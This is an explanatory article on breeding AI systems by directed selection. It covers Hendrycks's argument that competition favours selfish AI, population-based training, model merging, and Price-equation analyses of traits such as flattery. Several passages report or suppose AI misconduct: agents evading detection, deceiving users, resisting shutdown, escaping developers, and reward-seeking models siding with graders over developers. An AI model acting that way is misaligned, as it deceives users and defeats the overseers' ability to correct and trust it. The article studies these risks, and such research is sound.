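# Directed Selection of AI Systems: Breeding Toward Criteria That People Choose

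## Natural selection, artificial selection and the worry about competing AI systems

In directed selection of AI systems, people or institutions, called the selectors, decide which systems to copy, modify and keep. They choose by a stated rule or score that they have set, called the selection criterion. The approach is modeled on animal and plant breeding. A sheep breeder who wants more wool mates the woolliest animals and does the same with their lambs. AI developers who wanted systems with certain values would build each generation from the systems that showed those values best. Under open competition, systems spread according to what succeeds in markets, conflicts or computer networks, and nobody chooses the overall criterion.

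Between 2023 and 2026, biologists, philosophers and AI researchers debated how open competition would affect AI systems over many generations. They took most of their terms from evolutionary biology.

### The conditions for evolution

Evolution by natural selection needs three conditions, which the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. The members of a population must differ from one another (variation), offspring must resemble their parents (heredity), and some members must leave more offspring than others because of how they differ. None of these conditions requires DNA, or even life, which is why the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich call the process substrate-neutral in *The Selfish Machine* (2025).

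AI systems can meet all three conditions. Variation arises when, for example, two companies train the same general-purpose model further, one on customer complaints and the other on share trades, and end up with systems that behave differently. Heredity arises when a developer starts a new version from the old version's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the new system keeps much of the old one's behavior. Systems also differ in how much they reproduce. If customers prefer the more accurate of two assistants, its maker keeps building on it and competitors imitate it, while the other assistant disappears.

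Dan Hendrycks (2023) points out in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that heredity can be quite loose. Even a developer who trains a model from scratch reuses the designs, datasets and training environments that worked before. Web browsers evolved this way. Users left Internet Explorer for Chrome, Microsoft issued the last version of Explorer in 2022, and Explorer's replacement, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

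An appendix to Hendrycks's paper gives a stricter version of the conditions, from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. It adds that the trait must help cause the difference in reproduction, and that copying must not itself push the trait in a particular direction. These additions exclude population changes that come from luck or biased copying.

### Breeders and nature

Charles Darwin began *The Origin of Species* (1859) with animal breeding because he wanted readers to see how much pigeon fanciers and cattle breeders had changed their animals before he argued that something similar happens without a breeder. He wrote that he chose the name natural selection "in order to mark its relation to man's power of selection".

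Artificial and natural selection differ partly in who benefits. In *The Origin of Species*, Darwin wrote that "Man selects only for his own good," while nature selects for the good of the organism. Breeders can also hardly select for anything they cannot see from outside, whereas natural selection acts on every internal organ. That limit is a problem for anyone who hopes to breed AI systems for their values. Breeders also have to wait for variation. Darwin thought nobody tried to make a fantail pigeon until a bird appeared with a slightly unusual tail.

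Breeders also change animals without meaning to. Darwin called it methodical selection when a breeder works toward a distinct new strain, and unconscious selection when owners breed from their best animals with no thought of altering the breed. Unconscious selection can have large effects. Mr Buckley and Mr Burgess each kept Leicester sheep of pure descent from the same original stock for more than fifty years. Nobody suspected either man of bringing in outside blood, yet their flocks came to look like two different varieties. Neither man could have expected this result, even though both controlled which of their sheep bred.

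Lewontin's conditions can hold with or without a breeder, but Boudry and Friederich argue that the breeder determines the outcome. People produced meek, obedient dogs by killing aggressive ones or keeping them from mating, a process that meets all the conditions. Breeders of fighting dogs used the same process to select for aggression.

### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks argues that AI is heading for evolution without an effective breeder. The argument's two premises are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Selfish behaviour here means behaviour that spreads a system's own information, such as its code or design, often at the expense of others. It requires no selfish intention. For example, lions that kill the cubs of rival males leave more cubs of their own, whether or not they intend to.

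The premise about AI development rests on how competition puts pressure on the people who are supposed to be choosing. Companies give work to AI agents because agents are cheaper. After months without a visible mistake, they stop checking that work, and later they give the agents open-ended goals and access to bank accounts. A company that holds back loses business to one that doesn't. Hendrycks imagines one agent instructed never to break the law and another instructed only to avoid getting caught. The second agent has more options, so it generally performs better, and companies copy it more.

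Deception can spread the same way. An assistant that only appears useful can still sell, and training on users' approval rewards a system for agreeing with them when they are wrong. Resistance to shutdown also spreads, because people are less likely to switch off a system that their daily operations depend on than one that is easy to remove. Hendrycks describes military commanders who may rationally accept a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons because they believe they would certainly lose the war without them.

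Developers could try to breed the selfishness out of AI systems, but Hendrycks replies in an appendix that artificial selection "does not easily thwart natural selection". A rival can still build a less scrupulous and more successful system, and society may depend on a system before anybody thinks of removing it. His deepest objection is that when a company picks its most competitive model, the market has largely determined that choice. On this view, nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) makes the same case more briefly.

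Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks's argument switches between two meanings of natural selection. In Lewontin's minimal sense, dog breeding is also natural selection, and it often produced docility. Selfishness is to be expected from blind selection, where nobody with foresight is choosing. Hendrycks therefore needs to show that competition leaves selectors effectively blind, but supports this with an argument from incentives and illustrations from markets and biology, without measuring how strong the pressure is. Hendrycks also grants that unprecedented coordination between companies and states could remove the pressure, and urges them to attempt it. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems that reproduced and competed without human supervision would be a grave danger, but disagree with Hendrycks about whether market competition amounts to that.

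The harm might also take a long time to show. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a population of AI types that differ in how aligned their behaviour is. With fifty AI generations to each human generation, the average aligned share in three cases was still at least 0.87 early on, but the long-run values were 0.48, 0.20 and 0.38. The median time to come close to the long-run type ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human ones. Hendrycks imagines millions of AI generations in a human lifetime, and at that rate 2,200 generations would take two months at most. At either rate, good behaviour in early generations is weak evidence about later ones.

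### Between drift and lock-in

If Hendrycks is even partly right, unchecked competition may change the values of AI systems in almost any direction. This is called value drift, which is a change in the values AI systems act on that nobody chose and no agreed procedure approved.

In a July 2025 talk titled "Can goodness compete?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that the problem would remain even if developers learned to point AI systems reliably at good goals. Agents with good values may not always be able to copy the winning strategy and use what they gain for good ends. His deliberately extreme example is a "locust-like" value system that cares only about consuming and expanding. Locusts would burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. An agent that wanted to use the galaxy for something would refuse, and might fall behind. Nobody knows how a world of many competing AI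 systems would behave, and Beren Millidge said in a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in December 2025 that people have "no real clue".

The obvious remedy is to stop competition from deciding which values prevail. People would then have to decide, which seems to require choosing values now and fixing them. The result would be value lock-in, where some values can no longer change, whether or not they are right. A government with this power in 1700 might well have locked in slavery. Carlsmith counts oppressive and stagnant control among the risks of restraining competition, but still concludes that the best futures need a good deal of restraint.

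AI could also make a lock-in last. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* lists ageing and death, internal rebellion and foreign intervention among past sources of instability. Digital systems do not age, and they can protect stored goals with error correction and redundant copies.

Directed selection is proposed as a middle course between letting competition shape AI systems' values and fixing those values in advance. Selectors control which systems they copy, and they can rewrite the criterion by an agreed procedure. For this to work, values must be able to change under such a procedure without drifting. Whether they can, and what would have to stay fixed, is unsettled. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that fixing values in advance is not enough, but leaves open how to tell healthy value development from drift or manipulation.

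The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels named the two situations in a 2026 paper, whose abstract The Living Library reprints. In a breeder scenario, humans set the criterion and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment without human control. Directed selection is an attempt to stay in the breeder scenario. People disagree about how close AI already is to the ecosystem scenario. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry places it further off than Müller, Szathmáry and Steels do.

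*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, 2026) describes a weak point in the comparison with livestock. Farmers selected for traits, such as milk yield, that had no effect on their ability to control the animals' breeding. AI developers select for intelligence, and a more intelligent system may be better at deceiving or escaping them.

### Three things called drift

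Value drift is an outcome, whatever its cause, while two other processes that are called drift, or are easily mistaken for it, are causes.

Sampling drift is random change in a population that occurs because people copy only a few of its members. Biologists call it genetic drift. Suppose a developer trains twenty variants, ten of which happen to write in a formal tone, and keeps the two with the best scores in mathematics. If tone is unrelated to mathematical ability, there is about a 47% chance that both survivors share a tone, in which case the other tone disappears although nobody selected against it. Darwin noticed that variations that neither help nor harm may fluctuate or become fixed.

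The same can happen to things that matter more than tone. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Jonathan Eicher (2026) simulated models whose beliefs each had a score on an alignment test and a separate true value to the world. Selection acted only on the test score. When score and true value were uncorrelated, some runs ended better and others worse, and the average true value ended close to zero, at −0.028, with a spread of 0.120 across fifty runs.

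Copying bias is a systematic difference, in a particular direction, between parents and descendants that arises in copying or redesign, before any selection. Mutations in DNA are small and roughly random, but an AI system that designs its successor can make large changes that all tend in the same direction. Kenneth Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models a world where humans decide how much computing power to give each program's descendants, while the program determines what those descendants are. Selection and copying each contribute to change in the population's average. If every parent produces slightly more flattering successors, the average system becomes more flattering even when the selectors choose at random. In Harris's limiting case, each program has exactly one possible successor, so the selectors have nothing to choose between and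 fitness can decline to zero.

Value drift can come from sampling drift, copying bias, or selection itself, if the criterion rewards something other than what the selectors wanted. The remedies differ; for example, keeping more variants in each round reduces sampling drift but not copying bias.

### How far AI development already resembles breeding

Ordinary AI development already has much of this structure. A laboratory trains many variants, releases a few and builds the next generation from them. Eicher treats fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), changes in the mix of training data, and training on human ratings as forms of mutation, since each can yield a model only slightly different from its parent. The laboratory then chooses what to release mainly by results on benchmarks (standard tests).

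Researchers select among designs as well as individual models. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) identifies researchers' design intuitions, choice of benchmarks and peer review as the selection pressure. People have also kept control of reproduction. As Boudry and Friederich note, GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself with small variations and competing in the wild.

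In other respects, AI development is not much like animal breeding. Laboratories borrow from one another, so a model inherits from its rivals as well as from its own predecessors. A lineage, meaning a system and everything copied or built from it, therefore mixes with other lineages, whereas an animal pedigree would branch. Developers can also redesign a system from scratch and have some idea beforehand of what a change will do, while pigeon breeders had to wait for an unusual tail to appear.

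Ordinary development mostly lacks an overall criterion. Inside one laboratory, selection is often methodical in Darwin's sense, with people working toward a stated target. Across the industry, it looks more like Darwin's unconscious selection. Each developer builds from its own best models, much as Buckley and Burgess bred from their own sheep, and nobody has decided what AI systems as a whole should be like in fifty generations.

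## Deciding what is copied and how it varies

A sheep breeder has to select whole animals, but people who select AI systems have more choice about what they score and then copy or discard. Biologists call this the unit of selection. The unit determines what can change between generations and how much each generation costs.

| Unit | What descendants inherit | What varies | What a generation costs |
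|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The written instructions given to a model | Wording | Test runs only |
| Agent code | The program around the model, such as its tools and memory | Edits to the program | Writing the edits, then test runs |
| Network weights | The parent's parameters | Small random changes to them | Test runs of every variant |
| Training settings | A better learner's weights and settings | The settings | A stretch of training for every learner, then test runs |
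| Merged models | A mixture of several parents' weights | The mixing recipe | Building and testing every mixture |
| Model families | Weights, design, data and methods | Anything developers change | A new training run for every descendant |

Selecting prompts takes little compute because the model's weights stay the same. In *GEPA* (2025), a language model reads records of earlier attempts at a task and proposes better instructions. Across six tasks, this beat GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, by 6% on average and needed up to 35 times fewer attempts. But any bad disposition that training has given the model also stays in the weights. A prompt may counteract it, but it returns when someone runs the model without the prompt.

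Whole models and their descendants are at the other end of the scale. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats these as the real units of evolution and the training of a single model as development, comparable to an animal growing up. It adds that its evolutionary assumptions fit controlled experiments better than the commercial market.

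Such families already exist in large numbers on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analyzed 1.86 million models there. One IBM model had 146 descendants over five generations, although only two of its eighteen direct offspring had offspring of their own. Relatives resembled each other, as in biology, but two models fine-tuned from the same parent were on average more alike than parent and child. That can happen when many developers change a parent in the same direction, and descendants did tend to drop other languages and keep English. This looks like copying bias on a large scale, though the study compared the models' descriptions and labels, which may be a poor guide to how the models behave.

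### Population-based training

The best-known procedure for breeding neural networks came from the AI company DeepMind. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, wanted a better way to choose training settings. One such setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually fixed these settings in advance or tried many complete training runs, even though the best value often changes during a run. In a typical version of population-based training, developers do the following:

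1. Train a population of models in parallel, each with its own starting weights and settings.
2. After a fixed amount of training, score every model.
3. Replace each model in the bottom 20% with a copy of one picked at random from the top 20%, including its settings.
4. Multiply each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8, at random.
5. Continue training from there, and repeat.

Here is one round with five models and invented scores:

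| Model | Learning rate | Score | After the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0010 | 62 | Continues |
| B | 0.0005 | 55 | Continues |
| C | 0.0020 | 71 | Continues |
| D | 0.0001 | 40 | Becomes a copy of C, with learning rate 0.0016 |
| E | 0.0040 | 48 | Continues |

The average score rises immediately from 55.2 to 61.4 because a model scoring 71 has replaced one scoring 40. The new D then trains at a rate of 0.0016, slightly different from C's, to test whether that rate works better at this stage. If D leads the next round and E comes last, E becomes a copy of D. Three of the five models then descend from C, and any other traits peculiar to C have spread along with its high score.

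Jaderberg and colleagues compared the method with training the same number of models independently under random settings. With 40 models on a set of 3D navigation and puzzle tasks, the method raised the best agent's average from 93% to 106% of human performance. The figure rose from 147% to 181% on four Atari games, but only from 36% to 39% on StarCraft II exercises. Populations of ten or fewer gave erratic and sometimes poor results, because copying whichever model is ahead can commit the whole population to an early leader. Populations of twenty to forty were enough for consistent gains.

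### The Quake III agents

DeepMind next used the method to evolve the rewards that agents learned from. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in a version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry off each other's flag, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. The agents saw only the screen and the game's points.

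Winning was the goal, but the result of a game gives little information about which of an agent's 4,500 actions helped. Agents trained on wins and losses alone learned nothing. The researchers gave each agent its own table of rewards for 13 game events, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent (which sends the opponent back to base). Agents learned to collect these rewards through ordinary reinforcement learning, and selection then changed the tables. The system periodically paired two agents and used past games to estimate each one's chance of beating the other. If the stronger agent's chance passed 70%, the weaker agent copied its weights, settings and reward table. Each inherited value then had a 5% chance of moving up or down by 20%, and the agent played at least 1,000 games before it could change again.

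During 450,000 training games, the initially large reward for picking up the opposing flag shrank, while the reward for tagging and the penalty for an opponent's capture both doubled. Defending the home base became more common as the penalty grew.

In tournaments with 40 experienced human players, a pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. Two professional game testers practiced for twelve hours against one pair of agents and still won only 25% of games on new maps. On one fixed map, however, they learned the agents' favorite routes and won consistently after six hours. The agents had faster reactions and better aim than humans, but they still won more often than humans did when the researchers reduced their aim to human accuracy.

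The researchers chose winning as the criterion and let the rewards used in training evolve. Nobody decided that tagging should count for twice as much. This hardly matters in a game, but it matters for people who want to breed AI systems for their values, because what the systems are trained to pursue can change even when the selection criterion stays fixed. Selectors who want the training rewards to stay the same have to keep them from varying or check them separately.

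### Populations of language models

For a long time, population-based training was rare for language models. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues published one of the first systematic studies, *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, in November 2026. They trained eight copies of a four-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles, using reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers. The eight copies used 2,112 GPU-hours in total.

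The study changed the 2017 rules because short tests of language models are noisy, and frequent copying makes a population too uniform. Only a model that was far behind copied another's weights, while one that was slightly behind kept its weights and had only its settings changed. The researchers reported results on a separate set of puzzles that was not used to decide which models copied others.

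The benefit depended on how good the starting settings were. With carefully tuned settings, the population averaged 77.6% on the separate puzzles, against 75.4% for eight independent runs. Their best models scored 78.1% and 78.0% respectively, so a developer who planned to release only one model would have gained almost nothing. With poor settings, the independent runs averaged only 40.9%, while the population reached 76.4%. Copying models without changing their settings reached 70.1%, so most of the improvement came from replacing failing models with working ones.

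Another approach selects directly on weights. In an evolution strategy, developers make many slightly altered copies of a model, score them all and use the scores to build a single new parent. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, did this with language models of up to eight billion parameters and only 30 copies per generation. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more copies of much smaller networks. The new parent's parameters are

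θ(new) = θ(old) + α × (1/N) × Σ Zₙεₙ

where N is the number of copies, εₙ is the random change made to copy n, Zₙ is that copy's score relative to the average, and α sets the size of the step. A copy with an above-average score pulls the parent toward its own changes, and one with a below-average score pushes it away. No single copy survives, unlike in animal breeding.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. A three-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 10.0% to 60.5% correct, while the best reinforcement learning run reached 32.5%. The gap was much smaller for a one-billion-parameter Llama model, which reached 16.8% with the method and 14.5% with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning depends heavily on its settings, and the researchers tried only a small grid of them, so some of the gap may come from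 tuning.

Testing many copies of a large model takes a lot of computation if each one needs its own full set of random changes. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) builds each change from two much smaller blocks of numbers, so a computer can run many copies together and share most of the work. This allowed populations of up to 1,048,576 for a small language model trained from scratch. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) cut the number of tests for each random change from two to one.

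### Merging models

AI models can have any number of parents. In model merging, developers combine the weights of several trained models, often by averaging them. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024) keeps the parents fixed and breeds the recipe, which sets how much of each parent goes into each layer of the network and the order in which data passes through layers from different parents. *Model Merging* (2026) points out that this search takes a lot of computation because every candidate recipe must be tested separately. If only the mixing proportions vary, a statistical search that predicts which recipe to try next can get competitive results with far fewer tests, according to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026).

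A merged model can be better than all its parents. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, the biologist Giorgio Gilestro (2026) trained three specialists from one small model, for list puzzles, word puzzles and arithmetic. The merged model scored 65% across all three subjects, compared with 59% for the best specialist. On harder tasks with a larger model, merging by plain averaging only matched the best specialist, at 41%. Keeping the specialists separate and sending each question to the right one scored 50%.

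When only one of four parent models carries a useful change, an equal average dilutes it to a quarter of its size. Victorian critics raised the same objection to Darwin's theory, at a time when people thought offspring were blends of their parents. Genes are not diluted this way because each is passed on whole or not at all. Selectors who merge one model chosen for its values with three chosen for their skills should therefore expect the values to weaken, unless the other three share them.

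Repeated merging did worse still. Gilestro followed three lineages for six generations, and each learned a new skill every generation. Lineages that had to merge with one another every generation ended at 27% accuracy, while lineages that never merged reached 80%. Merging with an ancestor from three generations back gave 66%. Lineages that kept a merger only if it scored at least as well as the unmerged parent finished at 79%, and by the sixth generation they kept no mergers. Gilestro suspected that the lineages had learned conflicting answer formats, such as "yes/no" and "1/2" for the same kind of question. But moving that conflict to an earlier or later generation did not change when accuracy collapsed, so the timing is still unexplained.

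### Inheriting what a parent learned

AI systems routinely pass on acquired traits, because a developer who copies a model's weights copies everything the model has learned. Jean-Baptiste Lamarck thought animals also passed on acquired traits, but biologists rejected the idea. A blacksmith's children, for example, do not inherit the muscles that come from hammering.

Developers also often copy a model indirectly, by training a new model on its output. Each generation then learns from only a sample of what its parent could do. Gilestro trained an image network on handwritten digits, then trained each successor only on its predecessor's drawings. After fifteen generations, the number of kinds of digit had fallen from thirty to one. Adding 10% real digits to every generation's training data preserved all thirty. Selectors who want to keep a rare trait therefore have a reason to copy weights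 or to keep supplying examples of that trait.

AI systems can also take part in designing their successors. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents edit their own code, and the system keeps the versions that do well on tests. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares the speed of three kinds of evolution in a mathematical model. Members of the model's population repeatedly choose between two actions, only one of which pays off in each generation. A lineage grows fastest when the share of its members choosing each action equals the chance that the action pays off. At the start, one action's chance of paying off rises from 40% to 60%. One member in 10,000 already behaves in the new best way, and the rest are adapted to the old conditions.

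Under Darwinian evolution, behavior is fixed at birth, so the population improves only as the rare, better-adapted lineage outgrows the others. Under Lamarckian evolution, the badly adapted lineage also learns, closing 10% of its remaining gap each generation. Under agent-directed evolution, the badly adapted lineage first generates variants of itself, each of which closes a random share of the gap, up to half. An evaluator keeps the best variant, which then learns as in the Lamarckian case.

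Lo and Zhao measured how much growth the population lost by behaving less than ideally. The Darwinian population took about 145 generations to reduce this loss to 1% of its starting value, and the Lamarckian population took 22. The agent-directed population took 6.2 generations when it tried one variant per generation and 3.9 when it tried ten. The loss is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between actual and ideal behavior, so the gap has to shrink to a tenth. The Lamarckian figure fits this, since 0.9²² is about 0.098.

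The ranking depends on the assumptions. If learning closes only 1% of the gap per generation, the Lamarckian population needs 223 generations and is slower than the Darwinian one. Every variant in the model also moves in the right direction, which real attempts at self-improvement often do not. The agent controls only how many variants to try, which is much less control than in Harris's model, where a program determines what its descendants are.

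Faster adaptation is only useful if the evaluator is right. When Lo and Zhao gave the evaluator a wrong target, the learning lineage approached that target just as quickly, and extra variants sped up its approach. The population eventually recovered because the lineage with the right behavior still had more offspring in the real environment. Directed selection may lack this correction, because if selectors use the same faulty test to guide improvement and to decide what to copy, nothing in the procedure favors systems with the right behavior.

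### Selection and gradient training

Most AI training involves no selection among finished systems. Gradient training calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would improve the result, then adjusts all of them together. A selector gets much less information from each test, often a single score for a whole candidate. Gradients, when available, are usually the obvious choice for teaching a skill, although the Countdown results show that selection can sometimes compete.

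Gradient training requires access to the weights and a way to calculate how changing them would affect the result. Reinforcement learning loosens the second requirement because it calculates the gradient through the probabilities the model gave to its own actions, so the reward can come from a program or a person. Selection requires only that people can produce variants and score them. They can use it on the prompts of a model whose weights they cannot see, or on choices such as the order of layers, which cannot be changed in small steps.

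Selection also suits goals that concern a system's behavior as a whole. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used an evolution strategy to train models to report accurately whether they knew an answer. The score depended on the relationship between two outputs, the answer and the report about it, while standard gradient training works through examples one at a time. Many values also concern how outputs relate to each other. For example, people can tell whether a model treats two groups alike only by comparing its answers across many conversations.

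Developers can combine the two, as population-based training does. In one of the 2017 experiments, Jaderberg and colleagues trained translation models by gradient descent and selected them by BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality that gradient training usually cannot target directly. The test score rose from 22.30 to 22.65. Selectors could likewise train models for skill and choose among them by tests of their values. But each translation model took 2,000 gradient steps between chances to copy another model. If training pushes every model toward flattery, selectors can only keep the one that flatters least. The researchers advised that the training objective and the selection score should be correlated.

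## Calculating what a round of selection will change

When training pushes every model toward flattery and selectors keep the models that flatter least, the result depends on which effect is larger. The geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that separates the two. It applies to any trait that people can score, and it splits the change in a population's average from one generation to the next into two parts. One is the covariance of the trait with reproductive success, which is positive when members with more of the trait leave more copies. The other is the average change that happens in copying. In symbols,

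Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

where z is a member's score, w is the number of copies it leaves divided by the average number, Δz is the difference between a copy's score and its parent's, and E is the average over all parents. Because of the w in the last term, a parent with two copies counts twice and a parent with none does not count.

Suppose a developer scores four model lines for honesty and then decides how many copies each will leave:

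| Line | Honesty score | Copies | Score × copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Average | 0.5 | 1 | 0.65 |

The covariance is the average of the last column minus the product of the other two averages, or 0.65 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.15. If copies match their parents exactly, average honesty rises from 0.50 to 0.65.

Now suppose every copy goes through further training that makes it slightly more flattering and lowers its honesty by 0.05. The next generation scores 0.35, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.75, an average of 0.60. Selection raised the average by 0.15 and the training lowered it by 0.05, but a developer who looked only at the total would see a gain of 0.10 and might not suspect a problem. If the training had lowered honesty by 0.15, the same selection would only have kept the average where it was.

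The equation holds for every population because it follows from the definition of an average. For the same reason, it cannot forecast anything until somebody has measured or estimated both terms. A positive covariance does not show that the selectors rewarded honesty, because they may have chosen models by their mathematics scores, and the honest models may have happened to score higher.

### The breeder's equation

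Animal breeders need forecasts, so they use a simpler formula with an added assumption about heredity:

R = h²S

S is the average of a measured trait among the animals kept for breeding minus its average in the whole herd. Heritability, h², is the share of the differences in that trait that parents pass on to their descendants. R is the expected change in the trait's average in the next generation.

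If a developer tests many models for honesty and their scores form a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the top 20% average about 64, so S is 14. If heritability is 0.4, the next generation gains 0.4 × 14 = 5.6 points and averages 55.6. The rest of the selected models' lead came from things they could not pass on, such as luck in a noisy test.

In Price's equation, this shortfall is part of the copying term. If the four model lines had a heritability of 0.4 and no copying bias, line D's copies would average 0.62, because they would keep only 0.4 of its lead over the population average. The next generation would average 0.56, since selection would add 0.15 and copying would subtract 0.09. If every line left one copy, the average would stay at 0.50, because the worst lines' copies would improve as much as the best lines' copies declined. The breeder's equation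 omits copying bias, which changes the average even when every line leaves one copy.

The omission matters little for sheep, because their mutations have no strong overall direction over a few generations. It may matter much more for AI, since Hugging Face's model families show signs of copying bias. Selectors who know how much copying typically changes a trait can add that change to the forecast. If each round of copying lowers honesty by two points, the expected gain falls from 5.6 points to 3.6.

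Heritability also depends on how developers copy a model. Exact copies of a model's weights behave like the original, so if they score lower than it did, the cause is mostly errors in the test. A new model trained on its parent's output inherits less. Selectors would have to estimate heritability as breeders do, by comparing many parents with their descendants, and the estimate would apply only to similar models copied in a similar way.

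The people running the selection have more control over S, the selected models' average lead over the whole population. If they keep the top 5% instead of the top 20%, S rises from 14 to about 21 points and the expected gain rises from 5.6 to 8.3. These figures assume a large population. With only ten models, keeping the best two gives an S of about 12.7 points and an expected gain of 5.1.

### Side effects of selection

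Darwin warned that a breeder who selects for one peculiarity will almost certainly change others unintentionally, "owing to the mysterious laws of correlation". In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations some had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. Breeders call such a change a correlated response. Its expected size is

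CR = r × i × hₓ × hᵧ × σᵧ

where x is the trait under selection and y is the other trait. The genetic correlation, r, measures how closely the inherited parts of the two traits go together. The selection intensity, i, is S in standard deviations, or 1.4 for the top 20%. The two h terms are the square roots of the heritabilities, and σᵧ is the standard deviation of the second trait.

Suppose selectors score models for honesty and ignore tact, which has the same heritability and spread. If the genetic correlation between the two is −0.5, honesty rises by 5.6 points and tact changes by −0.5 × 1.4 × 0.4 × 10 = −2.8 points. Keeping only the top 5% would raise honesty by 8.3 points and lower tact by 4.1, so tact would still fall by half a point for each point of honesty gained.

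Reinforcement learning has similar side effects within a single model. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) treats a model's possible answers as a population. A training step changes how likely each answer is, so an answer's reproductive success is its probability after the step divided by its probability before. Price's equation then applies exactly. For traits visible in the answer itself, such as flattery, the copying term is zero, because the same answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model gives it.

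To test this, researchers trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Most versions of the training included a suggested answer with each question, and the share of correct suggestions ranged from 10% to 90% across these versions. They then gave the model wrong suggestions and measured how far its answers followed them.

When half the training suggestions were correct, one of three training runs ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. At 75% and at 90%, two of three did. The effect stayed near zero when 25% or fewer were correct and when there were no suggestions. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so suggestions help a model that cannot yet do arithmetic only if they are right more often than that. The reward did not include agreement with other people, but agreement became more common because it was correlated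 with correct answers.

Averaged across runs, the summed covariances came within 0.016 of the measured change in every version. But runs with the same rewards and the same share of correct suggestions could end very differently, and Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for results rather than predict them.

The researchers also tracked 15 internal features of a two-billion-parameter model as it learned to solve arithmetic word problems. Features that were initially associated with correct answers generally grew stronger, and those associated with wrong answers generally weakened. These changes leveled off after three to five of the 20 training steps, although the model's accuracy kept improving. A side effect may likewise be established long before training ends, so selectors who want to catch it early need to measure it throughout training.

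### Traits that work everywhere

Each of these experiments used one kind of task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers predict that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favors strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will score well and does that, whether or not it is what the developer wanted.

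Suppose a developer divides training equally among a hundred environments. A trick that works in only one of them can earn reward in about 1% of the training, while a strategy that works in all of them can earn reward throughout. Training therefore has many more chances to strengthen the strategy, even if the model rarely uses it at first.

*Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explores the same hypothesis in a toy model. In the model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate, however rare it is at the start. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is close to a straight line, so each tenfold drop in its initial frequency requires about the same proportional increase in variety.

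Careful reasoning also works in many environments, so varied training could favor it. The evidence about reward-seeking in real models is mixed. In July 2026, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that they had taught versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of training that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers wanted another. The later versions sided more with the grader. The LessWrong user vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result with Olmo 3, an open model, in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and found no such effect. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it shows only that the effect may not be universal.

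### Chance in a small population

Correlated responses have a direction that selectors could in principle predict. Sampling drift does not. Suppose half of a population of model lines write in a formal tone, and tone has no effect on which lines leave copies. If the next generation consists of N copies, each from a parent picked at random, the standard deviation of the share with a formal tone is

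√(p(1 − p)/N)

where p is the current share. With ten lines and p at 50%, this is √(0.25/10), or about 16 percentage points. A move from 50% to 34% or 66% in one generation would be nothing unusual. With 40 lines the figure is 8 points, and with 1,000 it is 1.6.

Over five generations of ten lines each, the standard deviation grows to about 32 points. The expected share is still 50%, since upward and downward moves are equally likely, but any one population may end up far from 50%.

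A stricter cutoff produces faster progress on the measured trait but more drift in every trait the selectors ignore. If they keep the best two of the ten lines for mathematics and copy each five times, the drift in tone has a standard deviation of about 33 points in a single generation.

### Harris's model of self-designing AI

The breeder's equation forecasts one round at a time. Harris asks what happens over many rounds when AI systems design their own successors and humans only allocate computing power. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power its descendants receive. Humans might base the allocation on how well the program does other work or on their own judgment after talking to it.

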